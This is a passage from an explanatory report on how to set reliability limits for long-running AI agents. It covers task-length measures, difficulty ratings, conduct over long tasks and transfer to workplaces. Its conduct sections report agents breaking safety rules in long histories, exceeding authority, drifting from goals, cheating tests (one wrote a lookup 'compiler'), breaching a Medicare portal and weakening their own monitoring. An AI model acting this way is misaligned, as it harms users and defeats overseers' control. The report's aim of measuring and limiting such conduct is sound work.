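The amount of context is harder to measure than it seems. Tokens are easy to count, but the count can mislead, since a slightly longer input was enough to lower a small model's accuracy in Zhao's arithmetic experiments. The handover test in the table is a better guide. The billing migration depends on little context if ten database engineers could each do a tenth of it without losing time, but on a lot if each would spend an hour learning what the last one did.

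Helping an agent remember does not necessarily improve its performance on long tasks. *Beyond pass@1* tested ten models with a scaffold that let the agent save notes and showed the model all of them at every step. On tasks longer than 30 minutes, the notes did not improve any model's average score, and they lowered Kimi K2.5's from 0.85 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Saving notes uses up steps, and the growing list takes up room in the prompt.

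Outsiders are less able to measure novelty than any other axis of complexity, because developers rarely publish their training data. A buyer can judge whether a migration is unusual for a database engineer, but not whether the model was trained on many similar ones. The developer can search its own data for similar tasks, so it has to supply this part of an envelope.

### Grading METR's tasks on these features

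An analysis in June 2026 tested whether these features explain why agents find some of METR's tasks harder than others of the same length. GPT-5.4 graded each task on about 25 factors, working inside the task's environment with the same tools as the agent. Most factors were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent could check its exact score without limit, whether a mistake could be permanent, and whether known approaches were enough.

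For each task, the analysis then calculated how far four models fell above or below the success curve:

residual = observed success rate − success rate predicted from task length

The analysis averaged the residuals of two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex). A factor that makes tasks easier for agents should correlate with positive residuals.

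Hardly any factor did so clearly. Three factors had been named in advance as the most promising, including combinations of easy checking and familiar methods. Their effects were small and uncertain, and one was in the wrong direction. Among the others, only whether known approaches were enough gave a significant result, and it was barely significant, on one of three statistical measures.

This is weak evidence that checking and novelty don't matter, because METR's suite is poorly suited to detecting their effects. Software can score every task in it, so the suite leaves out tasks that are hard to check, such as the evaluation-design task. Errors in the human times also add noise to every residual, and a run in which the agent cheats counts as a failure even if the agent could have done the task honestly.

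The June result also need not contradict the 2025 messiness ratings. Those came from older models, and they added up 16 factors, which can reveal an effect too faint to see in any one of them. But given the June result, a developer can't expect much better predictions from simply adding a column for ease of checking to METR's existing data.

### Recording human time and agent steps

*Beyond pass@1*, a framework from April 2026, takes a simpler approach and records two lengths for every task: the estimated human time and the number of tool calls a correct solution should need. The benchmark has 396 tasks, divided equally among software engineering, web research and document processing.

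Tasks that take a person the same amount of time can require different numbers of tool calls from a model. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks that take a person just as long need 15 to 25. On a document task, a person probably spends most of the hour reading, which a model can do in a few calls.

Scores fell with human time in software engineering but hardly at all in document processing. The framework divides each task into three to six weighted subtasks and gives credit for those the agent completes. These are the average scores across all ten models, where 1 is full credit:

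| Type of work | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

A single limit of 30 minutes would be too strict for document work and too generous for software. The averages also don't show differences between models. On tasks longer than 30 minutes, Llama 3.3 70B completed 68% in web research but only 12% in software engineering, while GLM-4.5 Air completed 50% in web research and 77% in software engineering. A developer therefore can't adjust a model's limit for a type of work by using the adjustment made for another model.

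Some of the drop in software engineering may come from the test's budget of 120,000 input tokens per run, which a task with more steps uses up sooner. All ten models had downloadable weights, and the strongest closed models might show a smaller gap. Both lengths were also estimates, although the researchers compared some of the human times with their own.

Step counts have a practical advantage over human time because the scaffold can track them while the agent works. Suppose migrations of this kind normally take 60 tool calls. If the agent is still working after 150, the scaffold can stop it and flag it for a person to check. The scaffold could not detect that a task estimated at eight human hours would actually take twenty.

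### Rating the demands of each task

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a more ambitious system, ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), which describes a task by what it requires. Its 18 scales run from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above (very high demand). They cover areas of knowledge, how unusual the task is, and abilities such as logical reasoning and identifying relevant information. One of the 18, volume, represents task length and rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need.

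A language model first rates each test question on every scale by following written rubrics. The researchers then measure each AI model's ability on each scale as the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success, much like a time horizon. Finally, they train a statistical predictor to estimate from a question's ratings whether a given model will answer it correctly.

Zhou and colleagues applied this to 15 language models and 63 kinds of task. Their predictor did better than predictors based on the text of the questions, especially on tasks and benchmarks it had not seen. An envelope needs that property because customers will bring jobs the developer never tested. However, the evidence comes from benchmark questions, not from agents that work for hours with tools. The scales also describe only what the task demands of the worker, not whether anyone can check the result.

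### Two eight-hour tasks

Suppose the billing migration includes two jobs that would each take a person eight hours. One is to rewrite the old system's tax calculations for the new database. The logic is intricate, but everything the agent needs is in the old code. The other is to work out, from years of emails, exceptions and half-finished policy documents, which refund rules the company has actually been following.

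A simplified calculation in the spirit of ADeLe treats each demand as a separate hurdle. If a is the agent's ability on a scale and d is the task's demand, the chance of clearing the hurdle is:

1 / (1 + e^(−2(a − d)))

The chance is 50% when ability equals demand, 88% when ability is one level higher and 98% when it is two levels higher. Multiplying the chances for all the hurdles gives the predicted success rate. With invented ratings on four scales, the two jobs come out very differently:

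| Scale | Agent's ability | Tax calculations | Refund rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Logical reasoning | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Identifying relevant information | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Unusualness | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Predicted success | | 76% | 39% |

The agent is about twice as likely to succeed at the tax calculations, although they need much harder reasoning. Most of the difference comes from the scale for identifying relevant information, where the refund job is at the limit of the agent's ability. An envelope of "up to eight hours" would treat both jobs alike.

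The profile also shows where help would be most useful. If an employee first picked out the 20 relevant emails, that demand would fall from 4 to 2, and the agent's predicted success on the refund rules would rise to 76%.

### What each added axis costs

Each added axis multiplies the number of tasks needed for testing. A model must complete 59 different tasks without a failure to support a claim of 95% reliability, as calculated in the section on success rates. Ten bands of task length would take 590 tasks. Four further yes-or-no axes would divide each band into 16 groups and bring the total to 9,440.

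Long tasks make this worse. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

Evaluators could save money by using the combined cost of the people and AI needed to finish a task, instead of human time, as the measure. Testers could then use agents as they normally would, which matters because few people now want to do long software tasks without them. But the cost of a given quality of AI work keeps falling, so evaluators would have to keep a separate, dated set of tasks for each period. Prices can also be misleading. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance jobs, a job's fee was not closely related to its difficulty for models.

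A developer can also test fewer combinations by estimating one effect for each axis and adding them. This assumes that the axes don't interact, which seems doubtful. For example, the lack of a good test may hardly matter in a ten-minute task but ruin a ten-hour one, where an early mistake can affect more of the later work.

Using an AI model to rate the tasks is cheap, but it introduces errors. A grader that is right 90% of the time on each of four yes-or-no features, with independent mistakes, puts about a third of tasks in the wrong group. On a finer scale, a one-point error can also matter. Rating the refund job's demand for relevant information at 3 instead of 4 would have raised the predicted success rate from 39% to 68%. The June analysis had this weakness, since only some of GPT-5.4's grades were spot-checked and several factors turned out to be vaguely specified.

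Most companies would do better to use these axes as entry conditions. A developer could limit its envelope to migrations that run on a copy of the database, follow written rules and have an automatic test for every rule. It would then need to test only such tasks, and could spend the whole budget measuring how reliability changes with length. The tax calculations would qualify if the company wrote the tests. The refund job would stay outside the envelope at any length, and an employee would have to settle the rules before the agent started.

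## Whether good conduct lasts as long as competence

An agent can pass every test of the tax calculations and still do things along the way that the company would not have allowed. Competence is the ability to finish the task. Conduct is whether the agent follows its instructions, stays within its authority, and reports the result truthfully. An agent that gets stuck and says so has failed the task but behaved well.

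Four kinds of misconduct matter most for an operating envelope:

- **Ignoring an instruction**, such as deleting customer records after the manager told it to ask first.
- **Exceeding its authority**, such as opening payroll files that the migration doesn't involve.
- **Cheating on the success test**, such as writing the expected answers into the code.
- **Misreporting the result**, such as claiming to have checked invoices it never opened.

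A success curve can hide all four because it records only passes and failures. An agent that ignores a rule can still pass. An agent that cheats passes if nobody notices, and if it is caught, its failure looks the same as an honest one.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* therefore distinguishes task completion, which depends only on the final state, from policy-compliant completion, which also requires that the agent had authority for every action and kept to every required condition. In one example, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the administrator account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting. The run failed, but if the wrong colleague had known the answer, it could have counted as a success even though the account was still renamed.

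### Rules that stop working as the history grows

Conduct can get worse while competence stays the same, as Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, showed with 103 scenarios involving tools such as email, finance and file systems. In each scenario, the user sets a task with a safety rule, such as asking for approval before deleting any email. After some harmless conversation, the user tells the agent to resume the task. The researchers varied the length of the history and whether the user repeated the rule, and ran each version five times. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had these results:

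| History | User repeats the rule | Completed the task | Completed it but broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Yes | 90.3% | 1.0% |
| Short | No | 91.3% | 1.0% |
| Long | Yes | 89.7% | 1.0% |
| Long | No | 88.7% | 12.4% |

GPT-5.5 completed about nine tasks in ten under every condition, so its success rate did not reflect the twelvefold rise in rule-breaking. Four other large models showed the same pattern. When the history was long, not repeating the rule changed their completion rates by less than 3 percentage points but raised their rates of rule-breaking by 7 to 9 points.

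A long history seems to affect competence differently from conduct. When Mittal padded agents' histories, the agents succeeded less often, but their success rates fell no faster as the number of steps increased. A developer therefore can't assume that agents stop following rules at the same length at which their success declines.

Shen and colleagues tested only one long setting, of about 6,000 tokens, which is short for an agent that works for hours. Their results show that the problem exists but not how it grows with length. Scaffolds that compress an agent's history may make the problem worse. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) explains that a summary written to keep information useful for the task may drop a safety rule that has not come up yet.

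Repeating the rule at the right moment solved most of the problem. Shen and colleagues automated this with software that stores each rule outside the conversation, restores it when a relevant task begins, and checks every proposed action before it takes effect. With it, GPT-5.5 broke no rules in 515 runs, and its rate of safe completion rose from 76% to 94%. On the small model Qwen3.5-4B, restoring the specific rule reduced rule-breaking from 31% to 4%, while a general reminder reduced it only to 28%. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes a similar design, in which software stores an obstacle's position outside the conversation and checks the route before a robot arm moves. A limit on conduct, like one on task length, therefore applies to a particular scaffold.

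### Long conversations and late information

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI has since started routing some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations about self-harm and suicide that it had chosen as likely to cause failures. This single average doesn't show how reliability changes as a conversation gets longer.

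*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, a well-known study, provides little evidence about the effect of conversation length. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, average performance was 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. The models' best results on each instruction fell by only 16%, but the gap between their best and worst results more than doubled.

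The drop appeared in conversations of just two turns, and splitting the instruction into as many as eight pieces made little further difference. The models tended to guess the missing details, answer too early and then rely on their own wrong answers. Putting all the pieces into one message restored about 95% of the original performance. The drop therefore came mainly from information arriving late, and it reflected poor work rather than misconduct.

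*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes the weakness to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, not to a lack of ability. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reports that even leading models still have the weakness found in the original study, although special training restored 92–100% of single-message performance in small models. The billing manager should give the agent all the refund rules at the start instead of adding them as the work proceeds.

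### Drifting from the assigned goal

An agent may also gradually stop pursuing the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this in a simulated investment firm, where the agent could pursue either high profits or low emissions but not both. Their main score measures how much the share of the budget spent on stocks that fit the assigned goal drops between a run without pressure and a test run. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift score is 0.2.

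In one experiment, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to its real goal of cutting emissions. All four models drifted further from that goal after a longer profit phase, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones.

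Length alone does not seem to cause the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler text of equal length, the models drifted much less. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless ones, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, but most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

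Newer models drift less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the 30-step test with pressure from news and stakeholders' messages, and every model except GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift. But when newer models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, many continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. A company that upgrades its agent halfway through the billing migration could have the same problem, because the new model would read the old one's history.

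Some of this drift may come from incompetence or confusion. Several models invested new money correctly but failed to sell old holdings, which counts as drift. Once the instructions specified that the whole budget included those holdings, GPT-5-mini stopped drifting. An evaluator has to rule out an unclear instruction before calling a deviation misconduct.

### Inconsistent errors on longer tasks

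Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They divided error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. Suppose the correct refund is $100. An agent that always pays $90 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. An agent that pays $90 half the time and $110 the other half has the same squared error, but all of it comes from variance, so its incoherence is 1.

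Hägele and colleagues tested models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually taking at least 30 samples per question. Incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer and took more actions. It was also higher in long attempts than in short attempts at the same question, although both groups were about equally accurate. The researchers expect failures on long, difficult tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

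This doesn't show that misconduct becomes more common on long tasks. Incoherence is a share of the error, so it can rise while the total error falls, and the experiments did not measure rule-breaking. The finding does affect which checks are useful, because comparing several runs can expose an inconsistent error but will miss an agent that cheats the same way every time.

### More room to cheat

Cheating has a more direct link to length. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of very long software tasks, some attempts to cheat took more than 30 steps, so a shorter task might have ended before the agent found a weakness to exploit. Attempts to cheat used only 5–45% of the tokens that honest work on the same task needed. On 15 of the 20 audited tasks, at least one run included an attempt to cheat, but no attempt earned a reward.

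*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between agents' pass rates on tests they could see and on hidden tests. The visible tests covered features one at a time, and the hidden ones combined them. For billing software, visible tests might check discounts and taxes separately, while a hidden test would check an invoice with both. The 30 tasks ranged from about 1,500 to 110,000 lines of code. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size.

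The benchmark seems to go too far in treating the whole gap as cheating. One agent clearly cheated by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests. But an honest agent could also produce a gap by building features that work separately and fail together. Code size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap. Whether the cause is cheating or honest failure, the billing manager needs more tests hidden from the agent when the job is longer.

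### How the scoring of cheats changes a time horizon

METR scores a run as a failure if the model cheats, whether by exploiting the test or by using a method the task forbids. It flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several human reviewers then decide the scores.

The effect on the horizon is usually modest when cheating is rare. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs across one set of tasks. But when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. The estimated 50% horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs:

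| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for estimating a long horizon.

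Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in four, fails honestly in three and cheats in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator leaves those runs out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. An evaluator who reports 57% is assuming that the agent would have done as well on the tasks where it cheated as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

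Cheating should count as failure when setting an operating limit, because the customer doesn't get the work. But this groups false claims of success with honest admissions of failure, although the false claims are much more dangerous to a company with weak tests. A developer should therefore publish separate rates for honest success, honest failure and detected cheating. METR believes that the prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

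### Misconduct in deployment

AI agents also misbehave outside tests. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misconduct by its agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government learned of the breach only in September, and that the prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. OpenAI has also described agents that weakened the monitoring of their own work.

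A model's poor conduct in testing can now delay its release. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

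A customer can't calculate a violation rate from the 19 cases without also knowing how many runs OpenAI's agents made, how long those runs were and what share of violations the company detected.

### What a conduct limit could state

The simplest conduct limit is the share of runs with at least one violation, reported separately for each range of task lengths. A developer could also use a rate per hour of human working time, which puts conduct on the same scale as the success curve. If violations occur at a constant rate λ (lambda), the chance of at least one in a task of length t is:

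P(violation) = 1 − e^(−λt)

At one violation per 1,000 hours, the chance of at least one violation is 0.8% in an eight-hour task and 3.9% in a 40-hour task. A company that accepts a 1% chance would have a conduct limit of about 10 hours. If the agent's success rate is acceptable up to 12 hours, the conduct limit applies because it is shorter.

The violation rate may not be constant. If it doubles after the fourth hour, perhaps because the agent has lost track of a rule, the 10-hour limit drops to 7. Developers therefore need to measure violations on long tasks instead of extrapolating from short ones.

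Violations also cluster. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three models played series of games in which they could cheat, and a model that had cheated once almost always did so again. Ten violations could therefore come from ten runs or from just one. Counting the affected runs avoids this ambiguity.

Hours can also be a poor measure of exposure. An hour of tax calculations offers few chances to do damage, while an hour of removing duplicate customers may involve hundreds of deletions. Shen and colleagues give a formula for such cases. If each opportunity carries at least a probability ε (epsilon) of a violation, given none so far, the chance of at least one in n opportunities is at least:

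1 − (1 − ε)^n

If each deletion has a 0.1% chance of being wrongful, the chance of at least one wrongful deletion in 500 is 39%. The developer could state the per-deletion rate, and the manager could estimate the number of deletions from the database.

These rates have to be broken down by severity. Reading one unnecessary file and publishing every customer's bank details are both breaches of authority, but no company would give them the same limit.

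### Why rare, severe violations are harder to measure

Severe violations can account for most of the cost of using an agent even if they almost never happen. Suppose ordinary failures occur in 20% of runs and cost $500 each, while a severe violation occurs once in 10,000 runs and costs $10 million. On average, ordinary failures then cost $100 per run and severe violations cost $1,000 per run.

Even hundreds of clean test runs may not rule out many violations in use. GPT-5.5 had no violations in 515 runs, which supports a violation rate below about 0.6% if all the runs were independent. But the runs covered only 103 scenarios, and if repeated runs of a scenario always agree, the upper bound is about 2.9%. A company running 10,000 similar jobs a year could then have nearly 300 violations.

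A developer can't predict severe violations by extending the success curve, because there is no established ratio between ordinary failures and severe violations. Improving the agent's success rate may not reduce severe violations at all. The test environment may also offer no opportunity for the worst violations; for example, an agent can't breach a government portal if the test isn't connected to one.

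Violations are also easier to miss than failed tasks, which a program usually detects. If reviewers catch only half of all violations, the upper bound doubles. Models may behave differently when they recognize a test, and METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misconduct was easy to see. If a later model showed much less misconduct, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

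A company can get stronger assurance against the worst violations by removing the agent's ability to commit them. If the billing agent has no password for the live database, it can't delete live records, however long it works. Engineers can test these access controls far more thoroughly than the model's conduct.

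## Whether a limit holds in other domains, tools and workplaces

A developer measures an agent's limit using the developer's own test tasks, scaffold and scoring rules. A billing manager then applies that limit to work with a different database, different tools and colleagues who have their own standards for finished work. The limit holds there only if the agent is about as reliable as it was in the tests.

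### Testing whether a limit transfers

To test whether a limit transfers, an evaluator measures the success curve in one setting, uses it to predict the success rate in another, and compares the prediction with the actual rate.

Suppose the developer publishes the shallow curve from the section on success rates, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.60, which predicts success on 56% of eight-hour tasks. The company tries the agent on 20 past migrations of that length, and only four succeed. If the curve applied to this company, four or fewer successes would occur in about one of every 900 such trials, so the manager can reject the published limit.

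The shortfall looks much worse as a time horizon. If the slope is the same in both settings, the two horizons are related by:

h₁ / h₂ = (o₁ / o₂)^(1/β)

- h₁ and h₂ are the horizons in the two settings.
- o₁ and o₂ are the odds of success, p / (1 − p), on tasks of the same length.
- β is the slope.

The odds of success here fall roughly fivefold, from about 1.28 to 0.25. Because the slope is shallow, the horizon falls fifteenfold, from 12 hours to 48 minutes. A moderate gap in success rates can therefore produce a large gap between two horizons.

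Other results may transfer even when the limit does not. If the better of two agents in the developer's tests is also the better one on the company's database, the ranking transfers. If agents improve at the same pace in both settings, the trend transfers too.

### Other fields and other tools

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) extended the horizon method beyond METR's own software tasks, using existing benchmarks that had some data on human performance. Horizons grew exponentially in other fields too, but their lengths differed greatly between fields.

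In preliminary results, the best models had a horizon of about an hour and a half in software. Horizons were roughly similar for science questions, contest mathematics, video understanding and Tesla's self-driving system. On OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer, the horizon was about 100 times shorter, or around a minute. Agents have improved much since then, so these figures are out of date, but METR still expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

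The OSWorld result matters even to a company that stays within one field. The billing migration resembles the tasks in METR's suite if the old system accepts typed commands, but it resembles OSWorld if the agent has to click through screens. A limit that a developer measured with a command line is poor evidence for the second case, even though a person might need the same eight hours for both.

### Human judgement instead of automatic tests

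Companies rarely accept work just because it passes a test. In August 2025, METR compared test results with manual review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the project maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points). METR reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and found that none was good enough to merge as submitted (METR, 2025).

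Much of the code worked as intended. METR's *Research Update* (2025) attributes the rejections to missing tests, poor formatting and low code quality. A maintainer might fix these faults quickly, so the agent's work could still save time, but it doesn't count as a success if the envelope is for finished work. With no successes in 15 reviews, the true acceptance rate could be as high as 18%, and the sample is too small to establish a new time horizon.

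Agents newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is an old model, do produce work that people accept. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with a paid professional's, and the agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 was at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 was at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

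The newer models also had stronger scaffolds (the software around the model), which may account for some of the sixfold increase. A customer with a different scaffold may not see the same increase.

### Public tasks and new ones

An agent may do better on public tasks than on new ones of the same kind, because the public tasks or their solutions may be in its training data. The evidence from METR's suite is mostly reassuring, since most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, some up and some down, when METR left out the public tasks.

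Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, with the 40% drop described in the section on task length. Four machine-learning research tasks accounted for nearly all of that drop. Opus 4.5 had succeeded on them in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of runs, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine because Opus 4.6 generally does well on optimisation problems. Four tasks out of 228 can therefore move a limit by almost five hours even without any leak.

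A larger gap appears in results from Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and tests. Mercor wrote new tasks in the style of GDPval, OpenAI's public benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, and kept them private. These are the scores of five models on both sets:

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's private tasks | Drop, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
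| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable 5 went from last place to first. The private tasks may be harder, which would lower every score even if no model had seen the public ones. But difficulty alone doesn't easily explain why Fable 5's score fell half as much as Gemini 3.7 Flash's. Mercor also has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks are inadequate, so an independent replication would be useful.

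Fable 5's results also show that one success rate is weak evidence of how well a model does professional work in general. The model scored 65.3% on Mercor's tasks and 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, though both benchmarks are meant to represent paid work.

### OpenAI's records of its own agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives unusually detailed figures on how coding agents perform in a real workplace. It covers tasks that OpenAI's research staff, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, had given to the agents since the start of 2026.

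OpenAI used an AI agent to assess whether each task had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. OpenAI counted only tasks with a ground-truth outcome, meaning evidence of whether the work had succeeded. Its chart of success over time also omitted any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Success rates generally rose from January to July, but people often had to step in. Over the previous six months, they had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

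OpenAI followed this in November with success rates for tasks that agents completed without human help. It used an updated method for the comparison, so the new rates don't continue the September series. The first two rows below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The other rows are a rough fit of METR's formula to those rates. The fit treats every task in a band as having the band's midpoint length on a logarithmic scale (2.8 or 5.7 hours).

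| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success without help, tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success without help, tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Slope of the fitted curve (β) | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Fitted 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The second result is sensitive to small changes in the data because it relies on extending a curve to tasks much shorter than those in the two bands used to fit it. If the October rate for the longer band were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

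The type of work made a bigger difference than its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. If tasks of the two types were similar in length, the October slope would imply a 39-fold difference in horizon. A single limit for "work at OpenAI" would be far too strict for the monitoring tasks or far too generous for the coding tasks.

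The rates may also overstate how well agents would do in ordinary companies. OpenAI's researchers help build these systems and use them every day, so they probably know which tasks to hand over. They also have large budgets. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work per day in October, at OpenAI's list prices. The billing company would need to check that its own agent still succeeds with a fraction of that budget.

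According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. Anthropic measured Claude's share of the work, while OpenAI measured how often delegated tasks succeeded, so neither company's percentage can be used to check the other's.

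### Naam's case against benchmark horizons

The technology writer Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. Naam compared estimates from benchmarks with OpenAI's internal 80% horizons and Google's for its Gemini 4 Argon model.

METR's suite can't reliably measure the strongest models, so Naam converted scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into METR-style horizons. The ECI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. A second comparison used *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasts very rapid progress.

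| Source of the 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI score of the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| ECI estimate for the best models on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

The middle row implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The rough fit above gave 16 minutes for OpenAI, so Naam's estimate is plausible. Multiplying 12 minutes by 33 puts the benchmark estimate for OpenAI's model at about 6.6 hours.

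Naam attributes the gap to task selection. Benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which favours clear-cut problems over the untidy ones people face at work. Naam also found that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Agents were automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

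The shallow slope inflates the ratio of 33, as it did in the billing example, so the ratio makes the transfer look worse than it is. The error is still very large for anyone setting a limit. On tasks of 6.6 hours, the benchmark estimate predicts 80% success, while the fit to OpenAI's October rates gives about 33%.

### How much of the gap has another explanation

Some of the gap may come from the benchmark figure, since nobody measured the 26.7-hour horizon directly. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour in February 2026. If that doubled every 3.6 months, in line with METR's latest trend, it would reach just under 4 hours by 1 September. Naam's estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models is about seven times as long. Part of the difference could be explained by a model far ahead of the trend, and Naam considers the possibility that Anthropic's models are well ahead. But comparing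 OpenAI's internal results with another company's model doesn't measure how well a limit transfers. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they concern matching models, and 6.6 hours is less than twice what the trend gives.

METR and OpenAI may also be basing task lengths on different people. METR times skilled outsiders who don't know the project, and on a handful of fixes to METR's own code, such outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long one of its own researchers would need, a 12-minute task on its scale could be a 1 to 3.6-hour task on METR's. This difference alone could account for much of the 33-fold gap, although a ratio from so few tasks on METR's code may not hold at OpenAI.

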